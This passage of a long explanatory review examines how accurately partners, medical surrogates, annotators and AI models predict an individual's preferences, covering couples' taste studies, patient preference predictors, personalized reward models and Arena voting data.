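| Correct when the partners' ratings differed | 33.9% | 26.1% |

The younger couples barely beat the majority baseline. The older couples did much worse than it, even though older people's tastes were more uniform and should have been easier to predict.

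Nearly all the gap between the two groups comes from items on which the partners disagreed. On those items, 48% of older people's predictions for their partner matched their own rating, compared with 37% of younger people's. The older couples seem to have assumed more similarity than the younger ones did, although they were no more alike.

Changing tastes don't explain the gap either. Most participants rated the items again six to eight weeks later, and older people were somewhat less consistent. But on items where people gave the same rating both times, the younger couples' lead grew to 8.9 points.

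The study compared different couples at one point in time, so it does not establish that 40 years of marriage make people worse at predicting a partner's preferences. The older participants may have had poorer hearing or memory, or may have predicted badly from the start. Scheibehenne and colleagues also deliberately chose unfamiliar items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people couldn't rely on remembering what their partner thought of them. People married for 40 years would probably predict better for dishes they cook for their partner.

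An experiment by Lerouge and Warlop avoids the problem of age because it varied only whom people believed they were judging. According to CBS News' *Why Our Loved Ones Hate Our Gifts*, couples who had been together for a little over two years on average predicted each other's taste in bedroom furniture. Half knew they were predicting for their partner. The others thought they were predicting for a stranger, and they tended to be more accurate.

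In further experiments, people learned their partner's real opinion after each prediction. Memory tests confirmed that they took in this information, but they didn't use it. *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences* (Lerouge and Warlop, 2006) reports that they relied instead on older, less informative beliefs about their partner. For example, a man who has long thought of his wife as a traditionalist may keep predicting that she will like oak wardrobes, even after she has rejected three.

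Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, found a case where acquaintance did help. They paired 186 students at random, and 60 said they knew their partner. Each student set a minimum selling price for each of ten lifestyle items, stated how many extra years of life would make up for losing each of ten health benefits, and predicted their partner's answers.

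For the lifestyle items, students' predictions correlated with their partner's real answers at 0.37 when the two knew each other and at 0.19 when they were strangers. But acquaintances' predictions also correlated more strongly with their own answers, at 0.61 compared with 0.42 for strangers. The acquaintances may have known more about each other, or they may have projected more and happened to be alike. The study can't separate these explanations because it adjusts for the predictor's own answers only across all the students together.

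Tunney and Ziegler gave the same task to 22 couples who had been together for 32 years on average. Their predictions correlated with their partners' answers at 0.33 for lifestyle items and 0.39 for health items, about the same as for the students who merely knew each other (0.37 on both). The two groups differed in age and much else, so the comparison is loose. Among the couples, though, those together longest showed the least knowledge of their partner's lifestyle preferences beyond what they could have guessed by projecting their own.

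### Confidence and accuracy

People who have known each other for a long time feel they know each other well, even if long acquaintance doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked people who were dating to predict their partner's answers to questionnaires about sexual history, self-esteem, personal qualities and favourite activities. The main analyses used 57 couples who didn't live together.

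People thought they had matched about 22 of their partner's 37 answers about activities, but they had matched about 11. On three of the four questionnaires, a person's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. On the fourth, about self-esteem, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.53.

People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident in their predictions on all four questionnaires, but they were seldom more accurate. The length of the relationship was linked to confidence only on the sexual history questionnaire, and its link to accuracy was never statistically significant.

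Couples who don't feel they know each other might break up early, so confidence could be higher in long relationships even if it doesn't grow over time. Swann and Gill therefore also followed 40 college roommates who had been strangers at the start of term. Over six weeks, their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. Their accuracy, measured as the correlation between predicted and actual answers, rose from about 0.42 to 0.47. The rise in accuracy could easily be chance, but with only 40 people the study could also have missed a real improvement.

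They attribute confidence to having a rich picture of someone, to which irrelevant facts add as much as relevant ones. A woman who learns that her boyfriend gives to charity and goes to church may become more confident that he has had few sexual partners, although neither fact is good evidence of that.

People do know something about their partners. When Swann and Gill matched predictions about activities with a randomly chosen participant's answers, the average correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.57 for the real partner's. But people can't easily tell which of their beliefs about a partner are accurate.

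Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the family studies. Spouses in Riyadh were the most confident of the three kinds of relatives but not the most accurate, and confidence correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well people predicted their relative's ranking after adjusting for their own views. In the older German-speaking couples, women thought they had got 69% of their predictions right and men 56%, but women and men were equally accurate.

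### Annotators who share the author's background

A company can't send each prompt to someone close to the user, but it can look for annotators who resemble the user. In a study of emotions in social media posts, Li and colleagues tested whether this helps. Six people labelled each post. Three were *in-group* annotators, who matched the post's author on age group, gender and race, and three were *out-group* annotators, who differed on at least two of these.

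Authors and annotators labeled each post with every emotion they thought it expressed, from a list of 27, or labeled it neutral. Because a post can have several labels, accuracy has to be measured differently. *Precision* is the share of the annotator's labels that the author also chose. *Recall* is the share of the author's labels that the annotator also chose. *F1* combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

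Individual in-group annotators had a slightly higher average F1 than out-group annotators (0.30 compared with 0.28) and slightly higher recall (0.39 compared with 0.35). Both differences are statistically significant. The difference in precision (0.32 compared with 0.30) could be due to chance.

One result makes the gap look enormous. When the researchers took a majority vote of each group of three, the median F1 per post was 0.29 for the in-group and 0.00 for the out-group. A median of zero means that for at least half of the posts, the out-group's vote included none of the author's emotions. That can easily happen when two out of three people have to pick the same emotion from such a long list. Averaged over the emotions instead, the gap between the two votes is much smaller:

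| Majority vote of | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The 2024 models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat both groups of people on F1, though in-group annotators did as well or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. The models' advantage came entirely from recall. They tended to select more emotions than the annotators did, which helps to find the author's emotions but also adds ones the author didn't choose. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race improved their scores by a statistically detectable but practically negligible amount.

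Confusing similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only part of the low scores. When Li and colleagues merged the emotions into seven broad groups, F1 rose to 0.47 for the in-group and 0.45 for the out-group, nearly eliminating the in-group's lead, and to 0.54 for the models.

The content of a post seems to have mattered more than who read it. Annotators did well when a post contained words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly with "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", whose author had marked love, excitement and optimism. They also struggled with comments taken from Reddit discussions they couldn't see, and with emotional-sounding posts that their authors had marked as neutral.

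Some of the mismatch may come from the post authors' own labels. The researchers judged 9.2% of these labels implausible given the post, but kept them because nobody else can check what an author felt. The demographic groups were also too small to show whether sharing one trait, such as race, matters more than sharing another.

Age, gender and race are crude measures of shared background. Two white women of 35 may have little else in common, and a shared profession or illness might help a judge more with some posts. Political party is also a crude measure, since Democrats in the vicarious-offense data described earlier often disagreed with each other about what was offensive.

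### When closeness helps

Closeness gives a judge more information about a person, but it also makes the judge assume that the two of them are alike. A simple model shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose a judge knows the person's answer outright in a share *k* of cases, perhaps because the person has said it. In all other cases the judge projects, and is right if the two happen to agree, which they do in a share *s* of those cases. Then

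accuracy = k + (1 − k) × s.

If the majority baseline is *m*, the close judge beats it only if

k > (m − s) / (1 − s).

Suppose 70% of people would refuse a treatment, and a husband and wife agree 64% of the time on matters they have never discussed. Always guessing "refuse" would be right 70% of the time. If the wife gives her own answer whenever she doesn't know her husband's, she has to know his in more than one case in six (0.06 / 0.36) to beat that baseline. If they agreed more than 70% of the time, she would beat it by giving her own answer every time. This calculation favors her because it assumes that whatever she thinks she knows is true. The couples in Lerouge and Warlop's study had beliefs about their partners that were outdated or irrelevant.

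This fits the taste studies. People predicted well where they and their partner really were alike, and they did better on subjects that come up at home. The couples in Scheibehenne and colleagues' study correctly predicted their partner's opinion of 46% of the dishes but only 33% of the kitchens. They also predicted strong likes and dislikes better than mild ones, presumably because people voice strong ones. For the same reason, the daughter whose father told her he was a fighter is in a much better position to judge for him than if he had never mentioned the subject.

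### Friends as judges of AI answers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked friends or partners to judge AI answers on each other's behalf. Such a study would be easy to run, since both people could rate the same answers.

The nearest evidence comes from a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, in which three annotators predicted the original participants' judgments of seven conversations. In pairwise comparisons, the weakest annotator was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the strongest was right 72% of the time. The best model averaged 66.5%. Seven conversations are far too few to rank three people reliably, but if differences of that size held up in a larger test, choosing an annotator who predicts well would matter more than matching annotators to participants by age or race.

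*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* had annotators pick the answers that famous people, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would prefer. The 2025 study reports that the annotators agreed with GPT-4 78% of the time on average. It doesn't compare their picks with the famous people's own, so the annotators and GPT-4 may have agreed because they shared a public image of LeCun. Many annotators also said they felt lost when comparing long answers, and a close friend of LeCun's would have the same difficulty.

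### Recruiting annotators

These results give companies little reason to select annotators based on how well the annotators think they understand users. A better method is to collect prompts for which users have already chosen between two answers, and see which annotators can match those choices.

The test should also record which answer each annotator personally prefers. An annotator who always assumes that users share his taste might still score 70%, but that score would measure only how typical his taste is. An annotator who can work out what users want will also be right on some prompts where his taste differs from the user's, and this is the ability to look for when the job is to judge for individuals.

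Annotators whose tastes are typical of users may be good enough for training a single reward model. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers but only 40% of annotators do. If the annotators project their own preferences onto users, most of their labels will favour long answers, and so will the model. With a panel in which 70% prefer short answers, the model would learn to favour short answers, as most users do, even though many individual labels would be wrong for the users who sent the prompts.

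Matching annotators to users by age, gender and race is an indirect way to build such a panel, and the emotion study suggests that the gain would be small. There can be other reasons to do it, such as when a text targets a particular group. But to match tastes in length, warmth and bluntness, a company could ask users and job applicants the same ten questions about those tastes and recruit applicants whose answers match the users'.

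## Giving the judge information about the person

Recruiting annotators with typical tastes works for typical users, but a stand-in needs to know something about a particular person to judge well for them. A patient can write down her wishes or discuss them with her family, and a company can show an annotator or a model the user's profile or past choices. Surprisingly, a randomised trial with several hundred families found no gain in accuracy from such information.

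### Directives and discussions

Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication*, tested 401 older outpatients and their chosen surrogates, using the same four treatments and nine scenarios as Smucker and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In the control group, surrogates made their predictions without help. In the other four, the patient first filled in an advance directive and the surrogate read it. Two groups used a directive about treatment choices in specific scenarios, and two used one about general values. For each kind of directive, the pairs in one group also discussed it before the surrogate made any predictions.

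None of the four interventions made surrogates significantly more accurate in any scenario or for any treatment. Among patients who had no directive before the study, discussion did make the patient-surrogate pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better, and made them more comfortable with the surrogate's role. The college roommates described earlier also gained confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

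The 2006 review that reported the 68% figure also found that surrogates who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient predicted those preferences no better than surrogates who hadn't.

Two smaller studies that Clayton and colleagues list suggest that discussion does help. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs by Sulmasy and colleagues, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. But families who talk about dying probably differ from other families in many ways. In the same analysis, not going to church was associated with a larger increase, 34%, though it probably doesn't itself make anyone a better surrogate. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs by Matheis-Kraft, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than surrogates who hadn't. Ditto and colleagues' trial deserves more weight than either study because it was much larger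 and assigned pairs at random.

Reading a patient's own directive may not have helped partly because directives are often vague or don't fit the decision at hand, as Funer and Hempeler (2026) point out in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. A father who writes that comfort matters most to him hasn't told his daughter whether he wants antibiotics for pneumonia. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two directives in the trial covered specific scenarios. Surrogates may also have kept predicting what they themselves would want, much as the couples in Lerouge and Warlop's study learned their partners' real opinions but didn't use them.

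The trial tested only whether directives make relatives better at predicting. If a directive clearly covers the situation, doctors can follow it without asking anyone for a prediction.

### Imagining and asking

People often try to understand someone else by imagining being that person. InstructGPT's annotators did something similar in borderline cases. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that tested this habit. Participants judged, for example, what someone was feeling from a photograph of their face, whether a person was lying, or which activities a spouse would enjoy. The researchers told some participants to take the other person's perspective.

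Most people asked beforehand expected this instruction to improve accuracy. It didn't consistently, and if anything it made participants slightly less accurate overall, while sometimes making them more confident. Participants relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no better. This supports the earlier doubt about telling surrogates to ignore their own wishes.

In the last experiment, participants who could find out the other person's views by talking to them became more accurate, while those who only imagined the other person's perspective did not.

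That result seems to conflict with Ditto and colleagues' trial, in which talking didn't help. The difference may be how closely the conversation matched the test. A wife who has just asked her husband what he thinks of camping has little to infer when she answers the same question about him on a questionnaire. A daughter who has discussed her father's values still has to work out whether he would want a feeding tube after a stroke, and she may fall back on her own opinion to do it.

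### When a fact changes a prediction

A fact can be informative about a person and still make no difference to a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose again that 70% of people would refuse a treatment. Half of them are religious, and 55% of the religious people would refuse, compared with 85% of the others. Religion is clearly related to the choice. But most people in both groups would refuse, so the best prediction for everybody is still refusal, and its accuracy is still 70%. In general, for a judge who knows which group each person belongs to,

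best possible accuracy = sum over groups of (share of people in the group × share of the group who give its most common answer).

The average here is 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 85% = 70%. Facts about a person improve the judge's accuracy only if they reverse its prediction for somebody.

Now suppose that one person in ten has told their family they would want everything done, and that only 20% of these people would refuse the treatment. For them, predicting acceptance instead of refusal raises accuracy from 20% to 80%. Average accuracy rises only from 70% to 76%, because the other nine in ten made no such statement. So a daughter whose father called himself a fighter has learned something very useful, even though such statements barely change the average for all families.

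Facts that don't reverse a prediction can still be useful. A doctor who knows that a patient's chance of refusing is 55% rather than 85% has more reason to keep looking for evidence. A predictor should therefore report a probability as well as its best guess.

### From similar people to the patient's own emails

Bioethicists have proposed several statistical tools for predicting incapacitated patients' choices. They differ mainly in how personal their data are. The 2007 population rule used no facts about the patient at all. The *patient preference predictor* (PPP), which Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014, would use facts about groups the patient belongs to. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, a PPP would work like this:

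1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their treatment preferences in hypothetical scenarios.
2. The same people report their age, gender, education, religion, health, attitudes and relevant experiences.
3. A statistical model learns how these facts relate to the preferences.
4. When a patient can't decide, staff enter the facts they have about the patient, and the model estimates how likely the patient is to want the treatment.

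Lamanna and Byrne later suggested an "autonomy algorithm" that would also search health records and social media activity, including which posts a person had liked.

The *personalized patient preference predictor* (P4) would go further, using a language model fine-tuned on text the patient wrote, such as emails and blog posts, and on health records. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed it partly in response to critics who said that a PPP, even if accurate on average, wouldn't respect the individual patient. Developers could also add the patient's answers to hypothetical treatment choices. Staff could then ask the model what the patient would want. Patients could decide how much weight each source should get, so a man who jokes a lot online could tell the developers to ignore his posts.

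This kind of P4 is still mostly an idea. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues, who include the people behind both proposals, wrote that they were working on a detailed prototype but had not completed or formally tested one. They think it is feasible partly because of the 85% figure for simulations based on interviews, but for the reasons given earlier, that figure makes the simulations look more accurate than they are.

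Critics doubt that ordinary text contains the right information. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that learning to write like a patient is different from learning to predict the patient's medical choices. A model could still predict those choices if the patient's text bore directly on them, for example through earlier statements about treatment or about the religious values behind a choice. One email that a man sent after visiting his brother in intensive care might reveal more about what he would want there than ten thousand emails about invoices and football, which would teach the model how he writes.

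His daughter could use that email too, if she knew about it. A search tool could find it among ten thousand others without imitating him.

This objection applies less to a P4 that learns from answers to treatment questions, because those answers do bear on the decision. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) criticises the field more broadly for racing towards complex models on the assumption that more data will bring predictions closer to patients' unknown wishes. The evidence on language models partly supports this criticism. Ahn and colleagues found that even with detailed survey records, a model could predict only a small part of how a person differed from others.

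### A predictor for Swiss adults

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working PPP based on machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models:

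- A simple model used demographic facts.
- A clinical model used data that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records.
- A personalised model used richer information about the person's preferences.

The researchers tested the models with *fivefold cross-validation*. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. Average accuracy was as high as 70.6%, and all three models predicted better than the participants' partners did.

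In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, which draws on the same survey, 65.2% of 1,469 Swiss respondents aged 58 or over wanted resuscitation. Always predicting "yes", the majority answer, would therefore score about 65%, roughly five points below the best model. The two samples weren't identical, so the true margin could be somewhat larger or smaller.

Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, puts accuracy at about 58% for partners, above 60% for the simple model and above 70% for the personalised one. These figures are the presenters' recollections, and they are too imprecise to show how much of the improvement came from the personal data. Assuming the personalised model scored just over 70%, personal and clinical data together added nearly ten points if the simple model scored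 61%, but less than two if it scored 69%.

The presenters also say that demographic facts such as age and sex influenced the predictions most. That could be true even if the personal data helped, since demographics may account for most of a model's accuracy and the personal data for a little more. The kind of personal data may also matter. According to the podcast, participants reported how important it was to them to avoid being a burden or dying alone, how often they prayed, and how lonely or extroverted they were. These are general descriptions, and someone who fears dying alone could reasonably want resuscitation or refuse it.

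About 800 participants had a partner in the study, but many of the partners answered "I don't know", which complicates comparing them with the model. If a study counts such answers as wrong, a model could score higher than these partners just by guessing. A fairer comparison would report accuracy for partners who gave an answer, alongside the model's accuracy on the same people.

Matching the survey answers perfectly might not be desirable. Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside a hospital has at most a 25% chance of surviving until discharge. After adjusting for social, regional and health factors, those who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. The survey can't show that telling people the odds would change their minds. But if it would, a predictor trained on their answers would reproduce a misunderstanding,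 and a well-informed surrogate could be right to disagree with the predictor.

### Learning from a person's choices

Researchers can show a model a person's past choices instead of describing the person. In a *discrete choice experiment*, people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several ways. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, for example, used synthetic data based on real patients' choices about cancer care. Each of 50 synthetic patients answered 48 questions comparing treatments that differed in expected survival, long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw some of the answers and predicted others.

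In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted treatment choices with an average accuracy of about 70%. In an experiment that varied the number of sample answers, accuracy rose from 53% with five, barely better than chance, to 64% with ten. Adding more sample answers after that helped little. Predictions were also more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously.

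That learning curve may not show the model learning about individuals. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that the 70% came from homogeneous data, in which the patients wanted much the same things. A model could do well on such data by learning what the average patient wants, and ten answers from any patient would help it do that.

Language models can also fail to use the personal information they are given. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested models on people's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing a language model 20 of a person's decisions brought little or no systematic improvement. But a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted that person's other choices with 82.4% accuracy, or 76.1% in a version that allowed indecision. So if a company sees no gain from giving a language model someone's past choices,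 those choices may still be informative, and a simpler model might make better use of them.

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system being developed in Singapore that asks people to work through scenarios and tracks how their priorities, such as living longer or not burdening others, shift with the circumstances. It then applies those priorities to new cases and shows which values drive each recommendation. An early prototype's recommendations matched participants' answers 86.7% of the time. That figure measures prediction if participants answered before seeing the system's recommendation, but if they saw it first, some may simply have gone along with it.

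Even an accurate predictor helps patients only if surrogates use it well. Suppose surrogates get 60 of 100 answers right on their own and 65 after seeing the predictions of a model that gets 80 right. They gained five answers, but would have gained 20 by copying the model. They might have trusted their own knowledge of the patient more than the model, or they might have been willing to follow the model but unable to tell when it was right. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by recording each surrogate's prediction before and after seeing the model's. If surrogates rarely switched, they didn't trust the model. If they switched often but gained little, they were following it in the wrong cases.

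### Annotators who explain their choices

He, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of personal information in AI feedback in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They tried to predict how individual annotators would judge chatbot replies, using each annotator's past judgments, spoken reasons, and interface logs of what they clicked on and for how long.

The 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgments, half about which of two replies was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. For each task, 21 annotators judged 100 conversations each, and they could pick either reply or "neutral". Afterwards they watched replays of their own sessions and explained their thinking aloud. The researchers set aside 60 of each annotator's 100 judgments for testing and gave four language models between one and eight examples at a time from the other 40.

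The table shows average accuracy. A random guess among three options would be right a third of the time.

| What the model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

An annotator's past judgments alone improved the model's predictions a little, and the annotator's reasons helped more. Interaction logs made predictions worse, even when the model also had the reasons. He et al. suggest that clicks are only indirectly related to what annotators care about. An annotator might spend a long time on a reply because it was good or because it was confusing. Summaries such as total reading time could work better than the raw lists of events used in the study.

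Part of the benefit came from using the annotator's own examples. Replacing them with another annotator's lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, which would not have happened if the examples had only taught the model how the task worked. Going from one example to four raised accuracy on both tasks, but going from four to eight made almost no difference.

He and colleagues recommend giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of the person's past judgments with spoken reasons. With this setting, the model's accuracy was 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than with no information about the annotator. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the setting from 64 combinations using the same judgments they used to measure its accuracy. Testing it on new judgments would give a fairer estimate.

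The hardest baseline for the method to beat was a simple rule that always predicts each annotator's most frequent label. For someone who usually answers "neutral", it predicts "neutral" for every conversation. On average, the language models scored 1.9 points below this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The recommended setting did better than the average, so it may well beat the rule, but much of what the other settings captured about a person could have been how often that person answers "neutral".

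He et al. also looked at the roughly one-fifth of cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority label for a conversation. A judge that always predicts the majority label gets all of these wrong, while the models got 36.7% right on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. The researchers treat this as evidence that the models use information about the individual. But randomly guessing among the three labels would get about 33% right, so the models did only slightly better than chance on the cases where knowing the individual matters most.

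Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict overall. So were those who often answered "neutral", especially on helpfulness. Projection creates the same difficulty for patients with unusual wishes, and here the difficulty persisted even when the judge had the person's own past judgments.

The study didn't ask annotators to judge the same replies twice, so it didn't measure how consistent their judgments were. Annotators explained their choices afterwards, and their explanations may partly rationalise choices they made for other reasons. The four language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the same examples. Collecting reasons took about five times as long per conversation as collecting logs, but the time saved by using logs is no benefit if the logs make predictions worse.

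### What to collect

These studies suggest that the most useful information is a person's answer to a very similar question. In Ahn and colleagues' data, an earlier answer to the same question was far more informative than a language model's prediction. Stated reasons come next, since they helped more than anything else that He and colleagues added. General descriptions such as age, job and personality are easy to collect and may add a few points, mainly for people whose group differs from the majority.

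For the father in the coma scenario, this would mean asking him, while he is well, about a handful of specific situations instead of his philosophy of life. Knowing his reasons would help with situations nobody thought to ask about. If he would refuse a ventilator because he doesn't want his wife to spend years nursing him, he might accept one for a week after surgery, but he probably wouldn't if his reason is that he can't bear the thought of a tube in his throat. No trial has shown that relatives would use these reasons well, and Ditto and colleagues' result suggests they might not.

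A company trying to predict which answer a user would prefer should likewise look for that user's choices on similar prompts. If the woman who wants to resign on Friday has twice picked a blunt answer over a gentle one when asking about money, those choices are probably a better guide to what she wants now than her age and city. A sentence from her about why she disliked the gentle answers would also help, because she may have found them too long rather than too soft.

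To test whether any information it collects about a user helps the judge, the company can substitute another user's information without telling the judge. If accuracy stays the same, the judge was relying on what most people want, and the company can save the cost of collecting the data.

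## Learning from the person's own feedback

A company that has collected a user's past choices can also train a reward model on them, so that it scores answers the way this user would. But a reward model usually learns from thousands of comparisons, and few users will make more than a few dozen.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, get around this by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. Their method scores every answer on several components that are the same for everyone, and gives each user a personal weight for each component:

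user's score for an answer = weight 1 × component 1 + weight 2 × component 2 + …

The chance that the user prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), as in an ordinary reward model, but *d* is the difference between that user's own scores for the two answers. The company works out the components once, from many people's choices. For a new user, it then has to estimate only a handful of weights from that user's choices.

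### Two weights from three choices

In this example, each answer scores 0 or 1 on two components, brevity and warmth. A new user makes three choices. The table shows how likely each choice would be under three possible sets of weights, where a negative weight means she dislikes the quality.

| Her choice | Brevity 2, warmth −1 | Brevity 1, warmth 2 | Brevity 2, warmth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cool over long and warm | 95% | 27% | 73% |
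| Short over long, equally warm | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| Warm over cool, equally long | 27% | 88% | 73% |
| All three choices | 23% | 17% | 47% |

In the first row, the chosen answer is one point briefer and one point less warm. With weights of 2 for brevity and 1 for warmth, *d* is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives 73%. After two choices, the best explanation was that she disliked warmth. Her third made it more likely that she likes both qualities but cares more about brevity.

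A real system searches over all possible weights, and with so few choices to learn from, it also needs a penalty on large weights. Weights of 20 and 10 would predict all three choices with near certainty, which is far too confident a conclusion to draw from three clicks.

The system learned little from the second question, because all three sets of weights led to the same prediction, that she would pick the short answer. It learned much more from the third. Shenfeld and colleagues' system selects pairs of answers for which the plausible weights give the most different predictions. In their tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

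The system finds the components in data where several people have judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers then had a language model suggest labels for them, such as "Informal vs. Formal". A label can leave out part of what a component rewards. If the warm answers in the data also tended to agree with the user, a component that looks like warmth will reward agreement too.

### A test with 28 volunteers

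Shenfeld and colleagues showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two answers per prompt. The system learned each person's weights from their first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers didn't know the task had two parts. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

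The interval excludes 50%, so the improvement is probably real, but it could be small. Some of it might also not come from personalization. If most people would prefer GPT-4o's answers with the same change in style, the adapted answers would win even if the system had learned nothing about individuals. Showing some volunteers answers adapted for somebody else would distinguish the two explanations.

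The components came from simulated users, which were language models following assigned traits such as a preference for concise answers. With these users, personalised answers won 83% of the time after 10 choices and 85% after 20. Real people were evidently harder to please, perhaps because their tastes are more complicated than two assigned traits.

### What Arena votes suggest about personal tastes

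A much larger dataset comes from Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models, and then vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a statistical model to 115,396 of these comparisons to estimate how much users value accuracy, length, formatting and other features, and how widely those tastes vary.

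The researchers then drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated range of tastes and gave a system ten finished answers to each prompt, from ten different AI models. They compared the answer it picked with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. When the system knew only the prompt, its pick had a predicted win rate of 54%. When it also knew the user's tastes exactly, the rate was 65%. (If the system picked Gemini's own answer, that counted as half a win.)

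A company would have to learn each user's tastes. In a further simulation, the system started with no information about the user and updated its estimate after every choice. Answers had higher utility, meaning value to the user, when the system knew both the user and the prompt than when it knew only the prompt. Ten rounds of choices closed 29% of that gap. Forty rounds closed 58%, and the predicted win rate rose from 53% to 60%.

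These are all predictions from the fitted model. The researchers collected no new votes and didn't follow users over time, and no real person compared the personalised answers with Gemini's. Arena links only some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting, and the estimates ignore those links. Some of the apparent variation between people may therefore be one person wanting different things on different days. The simulation also assumes that each user's tastes stay fixed, so if real tastes shift, 40 choices will help less than predicted.

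A person's preferences are likely to shift somewhat with the situation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, describe a user who prefers brevity while driving but more expressive answers in casual settings. Their reward model infers new criteria for each situation and uses the preferences of similar users to make up for sparse feedback. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, try to separate a person's lasting traits from the demands of the current conversation, and report notable gains in difficult tests where the situation changes.

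The benefit is even smaller in practice, because reaching 65% requires generating ten answers to every prompt. A system that used the prompt and 40 past choices to pick a model before anything was written had a predicted win rate of only 54%. Giving Gemini up to four plain instructions about the user's tastes, such as a liking for tables, took less computation and won 68% of the time when the tastes were known exactly. But links accounted for 42% of the gain from these instructions, and the statistical model counts links in an answer's favor even if they don't work.

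The estimates also show which tastes are worth learning. With accuracy held constant, only 9% of users prefer shorter answers, so a company that knew nothing about a user could assume they prefer longer ones and usually be right. The user in the worked example would be unusual on Arena. But 46% dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table, so always following the majority on either feature would disappoint nearly half of users.

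### Careless clicks and unusual tastes

Users know better than any annotator what they meant by a prompt, but nobody pays them to judge carefully, and some will choose whichever answer is easiest to click. Asking the same question twice can expose inconsistent annotators, but this is hard to do with users who are trying to get something done.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from two different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless users will choose each about equally often. If *m* is the share of comparisons in which people who judge carefully prefer the stronger model, and *a* is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

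chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + a × (m − 1/2).

With *m* at 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and a careless one 50%. Nobody can observe attentiveness directly, so an algorithm estimates it for each user given its current picture of the whole population, updates that picture from the new estimates, and repeats. The company discards labels from users who fall below a cutoff. In Cai and Li's experiments, training on the remaining labels produced a better model.

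A short record is weak evidence about any one user. If fully attentive and careless users are equally common, someone who picks the stronger model 7 times out of 10 is only about 2.3 times as likely to be fully attentive as careless. Someone who picks it 28 times out of 40 is about 27 times as likely.

The method also has trouble distinguishing carelessness from unusual taste. A careful user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time produces the same pattern as someone who would always prefer it but is attentive only a fifth of the time. Cai and Li mostly avoid this problem by assuming that *m* is known and the same for everyone, though they suggest grouping users when it isn't.

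That assumption conflicts with Fradkin and colleagues' finding that the best single model for 53% of users differs from the best model for the average user. A man who consistently prefers the weaker model's plain, short answers would look careless, and the filter would remove him. Removing him may be acceptable when a company is training one reward model for everybody, but it would be a serious mistake when the aim is to learn what he wants, because a general model serves users like him badly.

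### What a careful click still leaves out

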